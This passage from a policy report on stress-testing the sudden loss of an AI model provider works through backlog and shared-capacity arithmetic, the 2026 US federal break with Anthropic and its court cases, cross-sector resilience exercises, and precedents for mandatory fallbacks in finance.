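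Published results could also help attackers, because a report that named the provider behind most payment checks would show them which company to attack for the greatest effect. The UK authorities already publish lessons from security tests by theme, as in the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023). The Bank's forum on frontier AI also publishes its main themes, according to the *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* page. For a provider-loss test, the supervisor could send a fuller version to regulated firms and delay the public one until the worst weaknesses had been fixed. But a bank outside the exercise could not tell from a theme such as "some firms relied on the same fallback" whether its own fallback was the one those firms shared. Secret results also do little to help MPs judge whether the regulators have acted. And attackers may be able to guess much of the withheld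 information anyway, since AI companies often advertise which banks use their models.

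## Turning firms' answers into a system-wide result

In its written return, each firm estimates how long its own services would last without their main model. To get a result for the sector, the supervisor has to add up the work that firms would move, compare the total with what the surviving providers could take, and then recalculate each firm's result with the capacity it would actually get. Counting the firms that expect trouble is not enough, because firms that would cope well alone may be relying on the same replacement. The banks, providers and numbers in the worked examples below are invented.

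### One firm's backlog

A bank larger than the one in earlier sections gets 40,000 fraud alerts a day and has a fallback model ready to use.

| Symbol | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Alerts a day | 40,000 |
| m | Share of alerts the main model clears | 85% |
| f | Share of alerts the fallback clears | 60% |
| S | Alerts that staff can handle in a day | 8,000 |
| L | Largest backlog the bank can tolerate | 20,000 |
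| D | Length of the loss, in days | 19 |

On a normal day the main model leaves 6,000 alerts for staff, who could handle 8,000. The fallback leaves 16,000, so the backlog grows by 8,000 a day and reaches the limit of 20,000 after 2.5 days. When the model returns after 19 days, 152,000 alerts are waiting. New alerts take up 6,000 of the staff's daily capacity, which leaves 2,000 for the backlog, so the team needs 76 days to catch up.

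The general formulas are:

- **Time to breach** = L ÷ (N(1 − f) − S)
- **Time to clear** = D × (N(1 − f) − S) ÷ (S − N(1 − m))

If the fallback leaves no more work than staff can handle, the backlog never grows and the first formula does not apply. This bank's fallback would have to clear 80% of alerts for that to happen, or about 77.4% to get through 19 days without passing the limit.

The second formula shows that this bank needs four days to catch up for each day without its model. Systems that depend on computers rather than people can catch up much faster. *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework*, a Bank of England staff paper by Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues (2024), reports that when a fault stopped the Bank's settlement system for six hours on 14 August 2023, the system restarted at lunchtime and had cleared its backlog by mid-afternoon.

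Time to clear is also far more sensitive to staffing than time to breach. If its team could handle 7,000 alerts a day instead of 8,000, the bank would breach its limit after 2.2 days instead of 2.5, but would need 171 days instead of 76 to catch up. A supervisor who asked only for the time to breach would see little difference between the two teams.

The bank could shorten the queue by having the returned model recheck the waiting alerts before staff see them. If the model cleared everything the fallback could clear and more, it would leave staff with 15 of every 40 alerts that the fallback had passed on. That would reduce the backlog to 57,000 and the time to clear it to 28.5 days. The bank could also ask customers to postpone non-urgent payments. If that removed a quarter of the alerts, the backlog would grow by 4,000 a day and reach the limit after five days. *Thematic findings from the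 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (Mackinnon and Benjamin, 2025) lists slowing the build-up of transactions as a possible remedy, but notes that clients may not want to cooperate.

Firms also state their limits in different ways. Suppose two banks have identical queues that reach 20,000 alerts on day 2.5, and staff working in order of arrival would take another 2.5 days to reach the alert at the back. A bank with a limit of 20,000 alerts would report its first breach on day 2.5, but a bank with a limit of a 2.5-day delay would not report one until day 5, when staff reach that alert. The supervisor has to convert the limits to a common form before it counts how many firms breach on the same day.

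### When every firm needs the same spare capacity

Suppose that providers A, B and C carry 45, 35 and 20 units of the financial sector's AI work, and that each could take on 15% more at short notice. If A fails, its customers need another provider for 45 units of work. B has room for 5.25 units and C for 3, so together they can absorb 8.25 units, or about 18% of the displaced work.

Suppose also that A's customers are 45 firms with one unit of work each. Any one of them could move to B or C, because even C has room for three. Each firm could honestly report that its plan works, but if they all moved on the same morning, B and C would have room for only eight. Adeney and colleagues call this a form of correlated risk.

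Smaller providers would be easier to replace, but in this example the survivors could not fully absorb the loss of any of the three.

| Provider lost | Units to move | Room at the other two | Share absorbed | Spare capacity the others would need to absorb everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 8.25 | 18% | 82% |
| B | 35 | 9.75 | 28% | 54% |
| C | 20 | 12 | 60% | 25% |

The supervisor then has to rerun each firm's calculation with the shortage included. Suppose the bank with 40,000 alerts a day has improved its fallback so that it clears 80% of them. Staff can keep up with the remaining 8,000 indefinitely, so the bank's return shows no breach. But if the rush for capacity means the bank can send only 18% of its alerts to the fallback model, the model clears about 5,900 a day and leaves about 34,100 for staff. The backlog then passes 20,000 in about 18 hours.

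### Who gets served first

Some of the work A does for its customers matters much more than the rest. If urgent services such as payment screening make up 15% of A's load, they need 6.75 units, which is less than the 8.25 available. Whether those services continue depends on how B and C allocate their spare capacity. The table below assumes that 15% of each of the 45 firms' work is urgent.

| How B and C share their capacity | Urgent work completed | All work completed |
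|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | All of it at eight firms, little or none at the other 37 | About 18% |
| Every request has the same chance | About 18% at every firm | About 18% |
| Each firm gets an equal quota and chooses what to send | All of it, if every firm puts urgent work first | About 18% |
| Providers serve urgent work first | All of it, with 1.5 units left for other work | About 18% |

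The last column is the same in every row, so a supervisor that reported only total demand served would miss the difference between a sector that can still screen payments and one that mostly cannot. The gap between the second and fourth rows measures how much priority access would achieve without adding computing capacity.

Equal quotas work in this table only because the firms are identical. A payments company with 40% urgent work would get less than half of what it needs, while an insurer that mainly uses the model to draft letters would have capacity to spare. Giving priority to services instead of firms would solve this, but someone would have to define "urgent", and every firm would have a reason to stretch the definition. In this example, priority protects everyone only if firms label no more than about 18% of their work as urgent. A footnote in Breeden and Mackinnon's letter on the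 2022 test mentions an industry framework that defines critical sterling payments, and that framework could be a starting point for a shared definition.

Providers would also have to coordinate to give urgent work priority. If all of it went to provider B, it would exceed B's spare capacity even though provider C had room. If customers outside finance took half of the total spare capacity, the remaining 4.1 units would cover only 61% of the urgent work.

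### What 2026 showed about spare capacity

The 15% in these examples is an assumption, and evidence from spring 2026 suggests it may be too generous at busy times. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported in April that several AI companies were rationing use at once. OpenAI had set new daily limits for some subscribers, and Anthropic was metering use on weekdays between 8 am and 2 pm Eastern Time, which is 1 pm to 7 pm in London. The head of a cloud infrastructure company said all the power available through 2026 was already taken.

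Providers have a commercial reason not to keep many computers idle. They often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much. Adding capacity can also require finding chips, transformers and cables, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

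A single firm can switch AI providers during a compute shortage, but this does not show that hundreds of firms could switch on the same day. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reported that David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, had moved to OpenAI because Anthropic's service kept failing, although he preferred Anthropic's model.

OpenAI's customers used 6 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per minute in October 2025 and 15 billion in March 2026, according to The Decoder. That is growth of about 20% a month. As a rough comparison, taking on an extra 15% overnight would equal more than three weeks of growth at that rate. OpenAI could do that only if the computers were already installed and idle.

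Other evidence suggests that providers' capacity is more flexible. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, partly to free computers for other products, so a provider can make room by cutting less important work. Anthropic later gained the use of Colossus 1, a cluster of more than 220,000 AI chips, and substantially raised its limits for business software that calls its Opus models, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (2026), from the investor newsletter LongYield, had estimated that Anthropic's pledged funding would take 18 to 24 months to become working capacity. That may be right for new data centres, but an existing cluster can come into use much sooner.

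Many of the spring limits applied to subscribers rather than companies with negotiated contracts, so they are indirect evidence about what a bank would get. None of these accounts gives a provider's actual spare capacity. A supervisor without confidential figures should therefore calculate the result for a range of spare capacity values.

| Spare capacity at B and C | Units absorbed if A fails | Share of A's load | Share of A's urgent work, if served first |
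|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 2.75 | 6% | 41% |
| 15% | 8.25 | 18% | 100% |
| 30% | 16.5 | 37% | 100% |

The urgent work fits if B and C have at least 12.3% spare capacity. With less, they would have to slow down their existing customers' less urgent work. The supervisor should ask for separate figures for busy and quiet hours, since a London bank that could hold some checks until the evening might find capacity that was unavailable at 3 pm.

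In a model loss, A could serve some of the displaced work with its other models, so the shortage would probably be much smaller.

### How failed services could threaten financial stability

A service can breach its tolerance without endangering the financial system. The toolkit from the 2024 test covers the operational, financial and confidence effects that could make a breach a threat to the whole system, using categories from the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024). For each type of effect, Mackinnon and Benjamin give signs that firms and supervisors can watch for.

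| Channel | Signs to watch for |
|---|---|
| Operational | Counterparties unable to provide services, or a failed supplier that nobody can quickly replace |
| Financial | Higher funding costs, wider gaps between buying and selling prices, unusual trading volumes |
| Confidence | Firms hoarding cash or leaving markets, and talk of a run on deposits |

The effect on the system depends heavily on the size of the delayed payments. If each of the 152,000 alerts in the first example held up a payment of £2,000, the bank would have about £304 million stuck after 19 days, and ten such banks would have about £3 billion. That would be a serious problem for the people waiting for the money, but the Bank of England's settlement system handles over £700 billion on an average day. Delays in screening household payments would therefore probably not threaten the system through the financial channel alone.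 A much smaller number of large payments between financial firms could do more damage.

Capital would not solve such a problem, because a well-capitalised bank can still lack the cash it expected that afternoon. In the 2024 test, firms that provided services could lend to customers whose trades had not settled, but did not know enough about those customers' finances to be sure they could keep lending through a longer incident. A provider loss lasting weeks would expose this gap in their knowledge.

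Falling back on staff can also make market stress worse. In September 2022, falling UK government bond prices forced pension funds with liability-driven investment strategies to raise cash quickly. Adeney and colleagues report that manual processing at some custody banks, which hold securities for investors, caused delays that added to the stress. If a bank's AI model had been doing that processing, losing it in the same week could have had a similar effect. A backlog that may be harmless in a calm month can therefore be dangerous when markets are under stress.

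Confidence is the hardest channel to predict. Mackinnon and Benjamin place market dysfunction at the point where firms stop wanting to trade because they doubt that their trades will settle or that anyone will clear the backlog. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, written for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that people lose trust in algorithms faster than in other people after seeing them make mistakes, and argue that a sudden loss of trust in AI could contribute to runs. A bank that announced it could no longer check payments properly might worry its customers more than one that reported an ordinary computer fault.

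Two past incidents suggest that markets can absorb a good deal of disruption, but neither is good evidence about a loss in which the alternatives have no spare capacity and nobody knows when the model will return. When a ransomware attack hit ICBC Financial Services, a US broker-dealer, in November 2023, it disrupted some trading in US government debt, but traders could immediately use several other routes and the wider effect was limited. The Bank's settlement fault ended without missed payments, and engineers restored the system within hours.

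### Many firms on the same substitute

Suppose instead that B had unlimited spare capacity. All of A's customers could switch to it and every service would keep running, but B's share of the sector's AI work would rise from 35% to 80%. If B then had an outage, or its government ordered it to withdraw its models, the second loss would be far worse than the first. A supervisor should therefore recalculate each provider's share after the firms have switched.

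Firms on the same model may also make the same mistakes. Suppose two banks' fraud models each wrongly stop 1% of genuine payments. The chance that a customer is stopped by both is 1 in 10,000 if the models' errors are independent, and 1 in 100 if the banks use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time. The true figure for banks sharing a model would probably lie in between, because they give it different data and instructions. A criminal who found a type of fraudulent payment that the model always approved could also use it at every bank that had switched to that model.

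Herding, in which many firms act alike and magnify each other's effects, matters most when the firms' decisions move prices or credit. The FSB warned that common models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated and worsen cash shortages in a crisis. Cecchetti and colleagues also expect similar models to react similarly to shocks. These are arguments about how such models would behave, not measurements of banks that had switched to a common substitute.

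The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a simulated investment fund in which AI agents decided whether to withdraw their money. Agents that learned by trial and error, a method called Q-learning, all withdrew, even when the fund was sound. Agents built on large language models never withdrew when the fund was strong. When its condition was middling, agents with identical models and instructions differed in their predictions of what the others would do and in their own choices.

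A common substitute model would therefore not guarantee herding. However, when the researchers gave each language-model agent its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, the agents' beliefs became more alike and they took the same action. This result is less reassuring because real banks also have their own imperfect information. The game was far simpler than a bank's work.

A supervisor could measure the problem directly in the live tests by giving each firm's fallback the same 1,000 old cases with known outcomes and counting the errors that several firms made on the same case. Many shared errors in credit or trading decisions would be a warning even if every service had stayed within its tolerance. Shared errors in meeting summaries would matter much less.

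### What the supervisor should report

The supervisor needs four measures, each with a range. In the examples below, time to restore uses the 19-day loss. The measures that involve several firms use the sector of 45 firms with 15% spare capacity, where each firm is assumed to have the improved fallback that clears 80% of alerts.

| Measure | Definition | Result in the examples | Main source of uncertainty |
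|---|---|---|---|
| Services breaching tolerance | Number of important business services that pass their limit during the scenario, and the value they handle | From none to all 45 fraud-screening services | How well fallbacks perform on real work |
| Firms breaching together | Largest number of firms with at least one service outside its tolerance on the same day | None if urgent work goes first, about 37 if it is first come, first served, and 45 if every request has the same chance | How providers share out their capacity |
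| Time to restore | Days from the loss until the service is back within its limit | 38 to 85 days for the bank whose fallback clears 60% | Staffing, and whether the returned model can recheck the backlog |
| Demand served | Share of displaced work that other providers take on, with urgent work shown separately | 18% of all work, and between 18% and 100% of urgent work | Spare capacity at the surviving providers |

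Time to restore is shorter than the time to clear the whole backlog, because the bank is back within its limit once the queue falls below 20,000 alerts. After the 19-day loss, reaching that point takes another 66 days if staff handle every waiting alert, or 18.5 days if the model rechecks them first.

Small errors in firms' estimates can produce a wide range of results. If live tests showed that the first bank's fallback would clear between 55% and 65% of alerts, instead of 60%, the bank would breach its limit after 2 to 3.3 days and need 57 to 95 days to clear the backlog. The supervisor should therefore publish the lowest, central and highest results, and say how many of the estimates came from live tests rather than written answers.

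Including more firms does not necessarily narrow the range. If 45 banks made unrelated mistakes about their staffing, the errors would partly cancel out. But if the supervisor overestimated spare capacity at B and C, every bank's result would be too optimistic. The supervisor should test bad values of the shared inputs together, such as low spare capacity with heavy demand from outside finance, instead of changing one input at a time.

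For the most uncertain inputs, the supervisor can also publish the value at which the result changes. It may not know whether B and C have 15% spare capacity, but it can say that urgent services continue only if the two have at least 12.3%, assuming that other sectors take none of it and urgent work goes first. Providers can check that figure against their own records without revealing how much capacity they have.

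## Exercises outside finance

Hospitals, power companies and government departments buy AI models from the same few companies as banks do, but their regulators are less well placed to test the loss of a provider. EU financial supervisors have DORA's register of technology contracts, British supervisors can judge results against impact tolerances, and both have experience of joint tests. Most other regulators would have to start without any of these.

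Regulators outside finance should begin by choosing a few services, setting a limit on disruption to each, and then identifying which models those services need. This is easier than collecting supplier lists first, which would give a regulator thousands of entries and no way of telling which mattered.

Suppose a hospital receives 600 referral letters a day and a model picks out the urgent ones within minutes. Without the model, nurses can read 200 a day. After three days 1,200 letters are waiting, and an urgent one that arrives then will wait six days if nurses read them in order. If the regulator had set a one-day limit for urgent letters, it would record a breach on the second day, but otherwise it would learn only that the hospital had become slower.

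The electricity sector's exercises come closest to those in finance. The North American reliability standard EOP-008 requires the main grid operators to be able to move their control-centre functions to a backup within two hours. They must also show every year that the backup can run for at least two hours. This is effectively an impact tolerance with a live test, but it covers the loss of a control centre rather than a software supplier.

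### The US government's break with Anthropic

On Friday 27 February 2026, President Trump posted that every federal agency must immediately stop using technology from Anthropic, a frontier AI provider. Agencies "like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department, would have six months to phase it out. The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. About an hour after the post, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from any business with the company. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

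It was unclear whether civilian agencies had six months to stop using Anthropic's tools or had to stop at once. NASA said it would meet the government's six-month deadline, but the court found that eight civilian agencies had ordered an end to use, and most of them did so within hours. The Hill's *‘Nobody really knows:’ Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026) reported that thousands of staff at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had a few hours to save their work, and that some lost chats and code. Nearly three weeks later, several agencies still had no formal guidance beyond the president's post.

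The table combines reporting from The Hill, FedScoop (*NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*) and Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

| Agency | Use of Claude | What officials said about replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding, by about 100 engineers | They moved "easily" to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini |
| State Department | One of several models behind an internal chatbot | A source said the order vindicated the use of several models |
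| NASA | One pilot chatbot and another that it planned | It would meet the deadline, but it named no replacement |
| Office of Personnel Management | Early trial for summaries and drafting | The loss should not affect its work |
| HHS | General use by thousands of staff | ChatGPT and Gemini remained available |
| Pentagon | Classified work, including intelligence analysis | About 90% had moved by 10 September |

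None of these agencies reported that a public service had stopped. That is only mildly reassuring, because their spokespeople had reason to play down problems and most of the civilian uses were coding, drafting or trials. Treasury's engineers could check a new tool's code themselves. An HHS official expected far more work for agencies that had built whole systems on Claude.

The government also lacked a complete list of where it used Claude. FedScoop reviewed 20 agencies' 2025 AI inventories and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, although 100 of the department's engineers used it. The Department of Veterans Affairs named Claude as the model behind a security tool from Andesite AI, which accessed the model through Amazon's cloud.

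The Pentagon took much longer. On 5 March its chief information officer gave it 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. It missed that deadline because Claude was built into several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article citing the BBC. On 5 October, just over seven months after the president's post, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the department had stopped using the tools.

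Approving new tools also took time. ChatGPT was due in early July on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for unclassified work (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). It arrived on 31 August after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). A hospital or power company that has not approved a second model in advance should also expect delays.

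Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake, Vincent reported. He also said that users of Maven, the intelligence platform run by the software company Palantir, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. Palantir's technology chief said the switch from Claude had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both men benefit if the switch looks successful, and neither gave error rates or response times.

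The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after supplying it for the Pentagon's systems. Most banks and hospitals lack this advantage, which let the military keep using Claude throughout the dispute.

### How the courts changed the outcome

On 26 March the California court suspended the orders, and GSA, the agency that runs much of the government's shared purchasing, restored Anthropic's products. GSA's customers had been without them for 27 days, eight days longer than the public was without Fable 5 in June. On 27 August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, but it did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

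Anthropic had also challenged the Pentagon's exclusion under a separate 2018 procurement law, which only the federal appeals court in Washington could review. The court refused in April to suspend the exclusion and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that the risk of a supplier manipulating its product counts even if the supplier has good motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

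On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree. Will (2026) reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that GSA had extended its offer of Claude to agencies at $1 per user until the end of October. Another part of the government was removing Claude at the time.

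A test could include a similar reversal. If a court restored access on day 27 with an appeal pending, participants would have to decide whether to return to a model they might lose again.

The case is still much easier than the June suspension, which came with almost no warning. Agencies lost all of Anthropic's models, but the government gave itself more time. Only government bodies and some of their contractors had to move, so rival providers did not face a rush from all customers at once.

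### Exercises that could include a model loss

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US civilian agencies and infrastructure, ran two tabletop exercises on AI in 2024. In June, more than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours working through a simulated security incident involving an AI system. About 150 people took part in the second exercise, in September. CISA used the lessons in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, which sets out how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about such incidents.

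CISA's exercise had the right participants, but it dealt with attacks. Under the main federal law on information security, an event counts as an incident if it threatens a system's availability "without lawful authority". An export order like June's has lawful authority, at least until a court rules otherwise, so a plan that depends on that definition might not take effect. CISA could keep the participants and change the scenario to one in which a provider has to switch off its model.

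The information-sharing centre of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, runs a much larger exercise, GridEx, every two years. In November 2023 more than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations took part. Utilities participate from their own sites and adapt the simulated cyber and physical attacks to their own systems, while executives and officials hold a separate discussion. Reports on past rounds have recommended backup communications for when ordinary phone and internet services fail.

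A utility could add to the exercise the loss of whatever model it uses to sort outage reports or search its repair manuals. The model loss should have a separate session from the simulated attacks. The next round of the exercise is due in November 2027.

Cyber Europe 2022, an exercise organised by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, focused on health care. Over two days in June, more than 800 specialists from 29 countries dealt with falsified laboratory results, attacks on hospital networks and a threat to publish patients' data. The falsified results would be a good basis for a scenario in which an AI model gets worse without warning, since in both cases staff have to notice that a plausible answer is wrong.

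### Health care, electricity and public administration

| | Health care | Electricity | Public administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the loss threaten life? | Yes, if a model sorts or checks urgent cases | Indirectly, if it causes or prolongs a blackout | Rarely at once, though late benefits can cause serious hardship |
| Can staff work by hand? | Usually, but much more slowly | Yes in control rooms, less easily for forecasting | Usually, with growing backlogs |
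| Who could compel a test? | In the US, the agency that runs Medicare; in England, NHS England | In the US, the federal energy regulator, through NERC's standards | In the US, the White House; in the UK, ministers |

Health care is the strongest candidate for the first exercises outside finance. In June 2024 a cyberattack disabled Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. Doctors kept working, but hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments, and one hospital trust later said that a long wait for a test result was among the factors that contributed to a patient's death. Synnovis was not an AI provider, but the attack shows that patients can be harmed even while staff keep services running by hand.

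Without a new law, hospital regulators could also suggest the loss of an AI model as a scenario for the emergency exercises that hospitals already run. American hospitals must run two a year as a condition of Medicare funding, and NHS England expects a tabletop exercise every year and a live one every three years. Better-prepared hospitals would probably be the first to adopt a voluntary scenario.

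For electricity, the danger depends on how directly the model is involved in running the grid. Operators train to work with reduced tools, and conventional software does most of the second-by-second balancing. Losing a model used for writing reports would cause little disruption. The effect could be more serious if the model forecasts demand or schedules repairs, because a few specialists may have to do by hand what used to take a department.

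### NIS2 and the UK's cyber resilience bill

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers 18 sectors, including health, energy and central government, but not defence or national security. Article 21 requires organisations to manage risks from all hazards and to plan for business continuity, crises and weaknesses in their suppliers. A regulator could reasonably read that as covering the loss of an AI model. Article 32 lets authorities inspect and audit the most important organisations and demand evidence from them.

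NIS2 has no equivalent of DORA's register of contracts, and it does not require organisations to set a maximum disruption for each service. It also does not expressly let an authority make a whole sector act out the same scenario. Coverage is also uneven, since countries had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, but in May 2025 the European Commission warned 19 of them that they had not fully done so. In January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments, mainly to simplify compliance.

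The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend the country's 2018 cyber security rules to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers to essential services such as hospitals and power companies. An AI developer might qualify if it sold directly to those services, but one whose model sat inside another vendor's software would be harder to designate. The bill leaves much of the detail to later regulations, and it does not cover government departments.

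### Why one sector's exercise is not enough

Suppose an AI provider fails and a surviving rival has 10 units of spare capacity. The regulators for banks, hospitals and electricity each run their own exercise and ask the rival how much extra work it could take, and each gets the same accurate answer of 10 units. If each sector needs six units, each regulator will find that its sector is covered. But the three regulators have counted the same spare capacity, so in a real failure the rival would face 18 units of demand and could meet only 10.

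In a stress test of finance alone, supervisors have to guess how much of the remaining AI providers' capacity other sectors would take. A cross-sector exercise could replace that guess with figures. It would also expose shared vendors. If a company sells the same AI call-handling product to a bank, a hospital and a city council, it appears separately in each regulator's results, but all three customers depend on the same support team and the same quota at its second provider.

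Somebody would also have to decide whose work the remaining providers handle first. A financial regulator can rank payment screening above marketing letters but has no authority to rank it against hospital referrals. Without a decision, providers would choose for themselves and might favour their largest contracts.

Governments could also claim a surviving provider's capacity for themselves. The US Defense Production Act lets Washington put its orders ahead of other customers', and Hegseth threatened in February to use it to make Anthropic supply the Pentagon on his terms. If Washington used the Act to claim a surviving provider's capacity, a hospital in Manchester or a bank in Frankfurt would have little say. A purely national exercise probably wouldn't cover this risk.

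In the United States, the most obvious place to run such a test is Cyber Storm, a national exercise that CISA holds about every two years. The April 2024 exercise focused on cloud services and involved more than 2,000 people from many sectors and several countries. A cheaper first step would be for sector regulators to send their estimates of urgent demand to one body, which would then ask each remaining provider whether it could meet the total.

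## Which results would justify mandatory fallbacks

Whether failures in a stress test justify mandatory fallbacks depends on what went wrong, who suffered, and whether the proposed rule would have helped. Firms may fix the problems without a rule once they know about them, and the required fallback may fail too. A mandate also costs money every year, even if the loss it guards against never happens.

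### Eight possible requirements

The table runs roughly from the lightest requirement to the heaviest.

| Requirement | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Firms and their software vendors | Tell the supervisor which model and provider each important business service uses, and report changes |
| Notice periods in contracts | Firms, when they negotiate with providers | Buy only from providers that promise a set warning, such as 90 days, before they withdraw a model |
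| Tested exit plans | Firms | Rehearse leaving the provider and show the supervisor the results |
| Minimum staff capacity | Firms | Keep enough trained people to handle a set share of the work by hand |
| Second provider approved in advance | Firms | Sign a contract with another AI company, test its model and finish the risk checks before any loss |
| Self-hosted model | Firms | Keep an open-weight model ready on computers they control, with room for urgent work |
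| Concentration limit | Firms, and the supervisor that shares out the limit | Keep one provider's share of important services below a ceiling |
| Duties on providers | AI developers and cloud companies | Reserve capacity for vital services, and serve those services first when a rival fails |

The order would differ between firms. At the hypothetical bank, enough staff to review every held payment by hand could easily cost more than a contract with a second provider.

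Notice periods would help only when the provider makes the decision, as in a planned retirement or some safety withdrawals, and not when a government gives the order.

An international standard generally stops a bank from lending more than 25% of its core capital to one borrower. A sector-wide limit on the use of one AI provider would be harder to apply, because a bank can add up its own loans but cannot see how many other banks use its provider. The supervisor would have to tell particular firms to switch providers. A limit for each firm would be simpler, but every bank could comply by splitting its work between the same two providers.

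A provider required to reserve capacity would have to keep some computers idle, or interrupt less important work when a rival failed, and customers would probably pay higher prices as a result. Regulators would also need legal authority over the provider, and neither the EU nor the UK has yet designated a specialist AI developer as a critical supplier.

### Back-up sites in the United States

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American regulators worried that a single disaster in New York could stop securities trades and large payments from settling across the country. In April 2003, the Federal Reserve, OCC and SEC issued their *Interagency Paper on Sound Practices*, on making the financial system more resilient. The paper set expectations for back-up sites for clearing and settlement, the steps after a trade in which firms confirm what they owe each other and then exchange the money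 and securities.

The agencies asked the organisations that all other firms rely on for settlement to aim to resume operations within two hours. Firms that handled at least 5% of the value in a critical market had to plan to recover the same day, ideally within four hours. Back-up sites could not depend on the same transport, telecoms, water or power as the main site.

The agencies reasoned that one firm's failure to pay can leave others unable to pay, and that some firms had no immediate substitute. A firm has too little reason to spend money preventing such a chain of failures, because most of the harm falls on others. The same argument would apply to a bank whose AI model screens payments.

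About 90 organisations and individuals commented on the draft. Most preferred guidance to a formal rule. Some warned that strict distance and staffing requirements could drive firms out of certain markets and leave those markets more concentrated. Others asked the government to pay part of the cost. The agencies kept the guidance format and dropped an earlier suggestion that back-up sites be hundreds of miles away, according to WatersTechnology's *US Agencies’ Paper Focuses on Back Office*.

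It was still expensive. The finance magazine CFO reported in 2006 that all but one of the central organisations had to set up completely new data and operations sites. But GAO's *Financial Market Preparedness* (2007), an audit for Congress, found that while three of seven organisations critical to the securities markets had lacked adequate distant back-ups in 2004, all seven had them by September 2006. One of the three had built a data centre more than 1,000 miles away that could take over in under two hours and lose less than a minute of data.

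The paper deserves only part of the credit, because the attacks had frightened the firms as well as the regulators. However, the agencies also contacted each firm that seemed to meet the threshold and reviewed its plans, so a firm would have found the guidance hard to ignore.

### Card payments in Sweden and bank accounts in Finland

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, is legally required to make sure people can pay in a crisis. Swedes use little cash, and a card payment normally needs a data link between the shop and the customer's bank. The Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) sets out an agreement to keep card sales of food, medicine and fuel going for up to seven days without that link.

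Banks issue cards whose chips can approve purchases without contacting the bank, up to a total that covers a household's essentials for a week. The card networks let shops accept these purchases at the bank's risk, with a limit of at least SEK 2,000 per purchase. Payment processors update the shops' terminals, and shops must be able to store a week of transactions. A terminal must try to reach the bank before accepting an offline purchase, so that people can't use offline payments to avoid a balance check.

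The scheme began on 1 July 2026, according to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026). It needs a physical card and a PIN, so customers who carry only a phone cannot use it. It is only five months old, so there is little evidence of how it would perform in a real week-long breakdown. The participants agreed only that they "shall strive to" make the changes, although the Riksbank's regulations on crisis preparedness already covered six of the banks.

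Finland's Act 666/2022 requires banks to regularly send data on customers' accounts and debit cards to the Financial Stability Authority, according to the Bank of Finland's *Securing daily payments*. If a bank suffers a long disruption, the government can activate a national emergency system that lets the bank's customers receive wages, make transfers, pay by debit card and withdraw cash from some machines. The state paid the €6.6 million set-up cost, and banks' fees cover the upkeep, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Securing daily payments*.

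Both countries protect a short list of essentials instead of normal service, which helps keep the cost down. A rule on AI could do the same by covering, for example, wages and benefits but not marketing. Finland's system would be harder to copy, partly because moving customers' data into it may take a few days, which is too slow for a service with a 24-hour limit. The state also could not copy a closed fraud model's judgement into its own system as it could an account balance, because only the balance means the same thing in any computer system.

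### Four conditions for a mandate

A mandate would be justified if the test met four conditions:

1. Important business services breach their impact tolerances under a severe but plausible loss.
2. The harm falls on people outside the firm, or on many firms at once.
3. The fallback works in the test when every firm uses it at the same time.
4. Lighter measures would not be enough.

The first two rest on criteria that supervisors have published. The third and fourth are proposals based on the precedents and the arithmetic of shared capacity.

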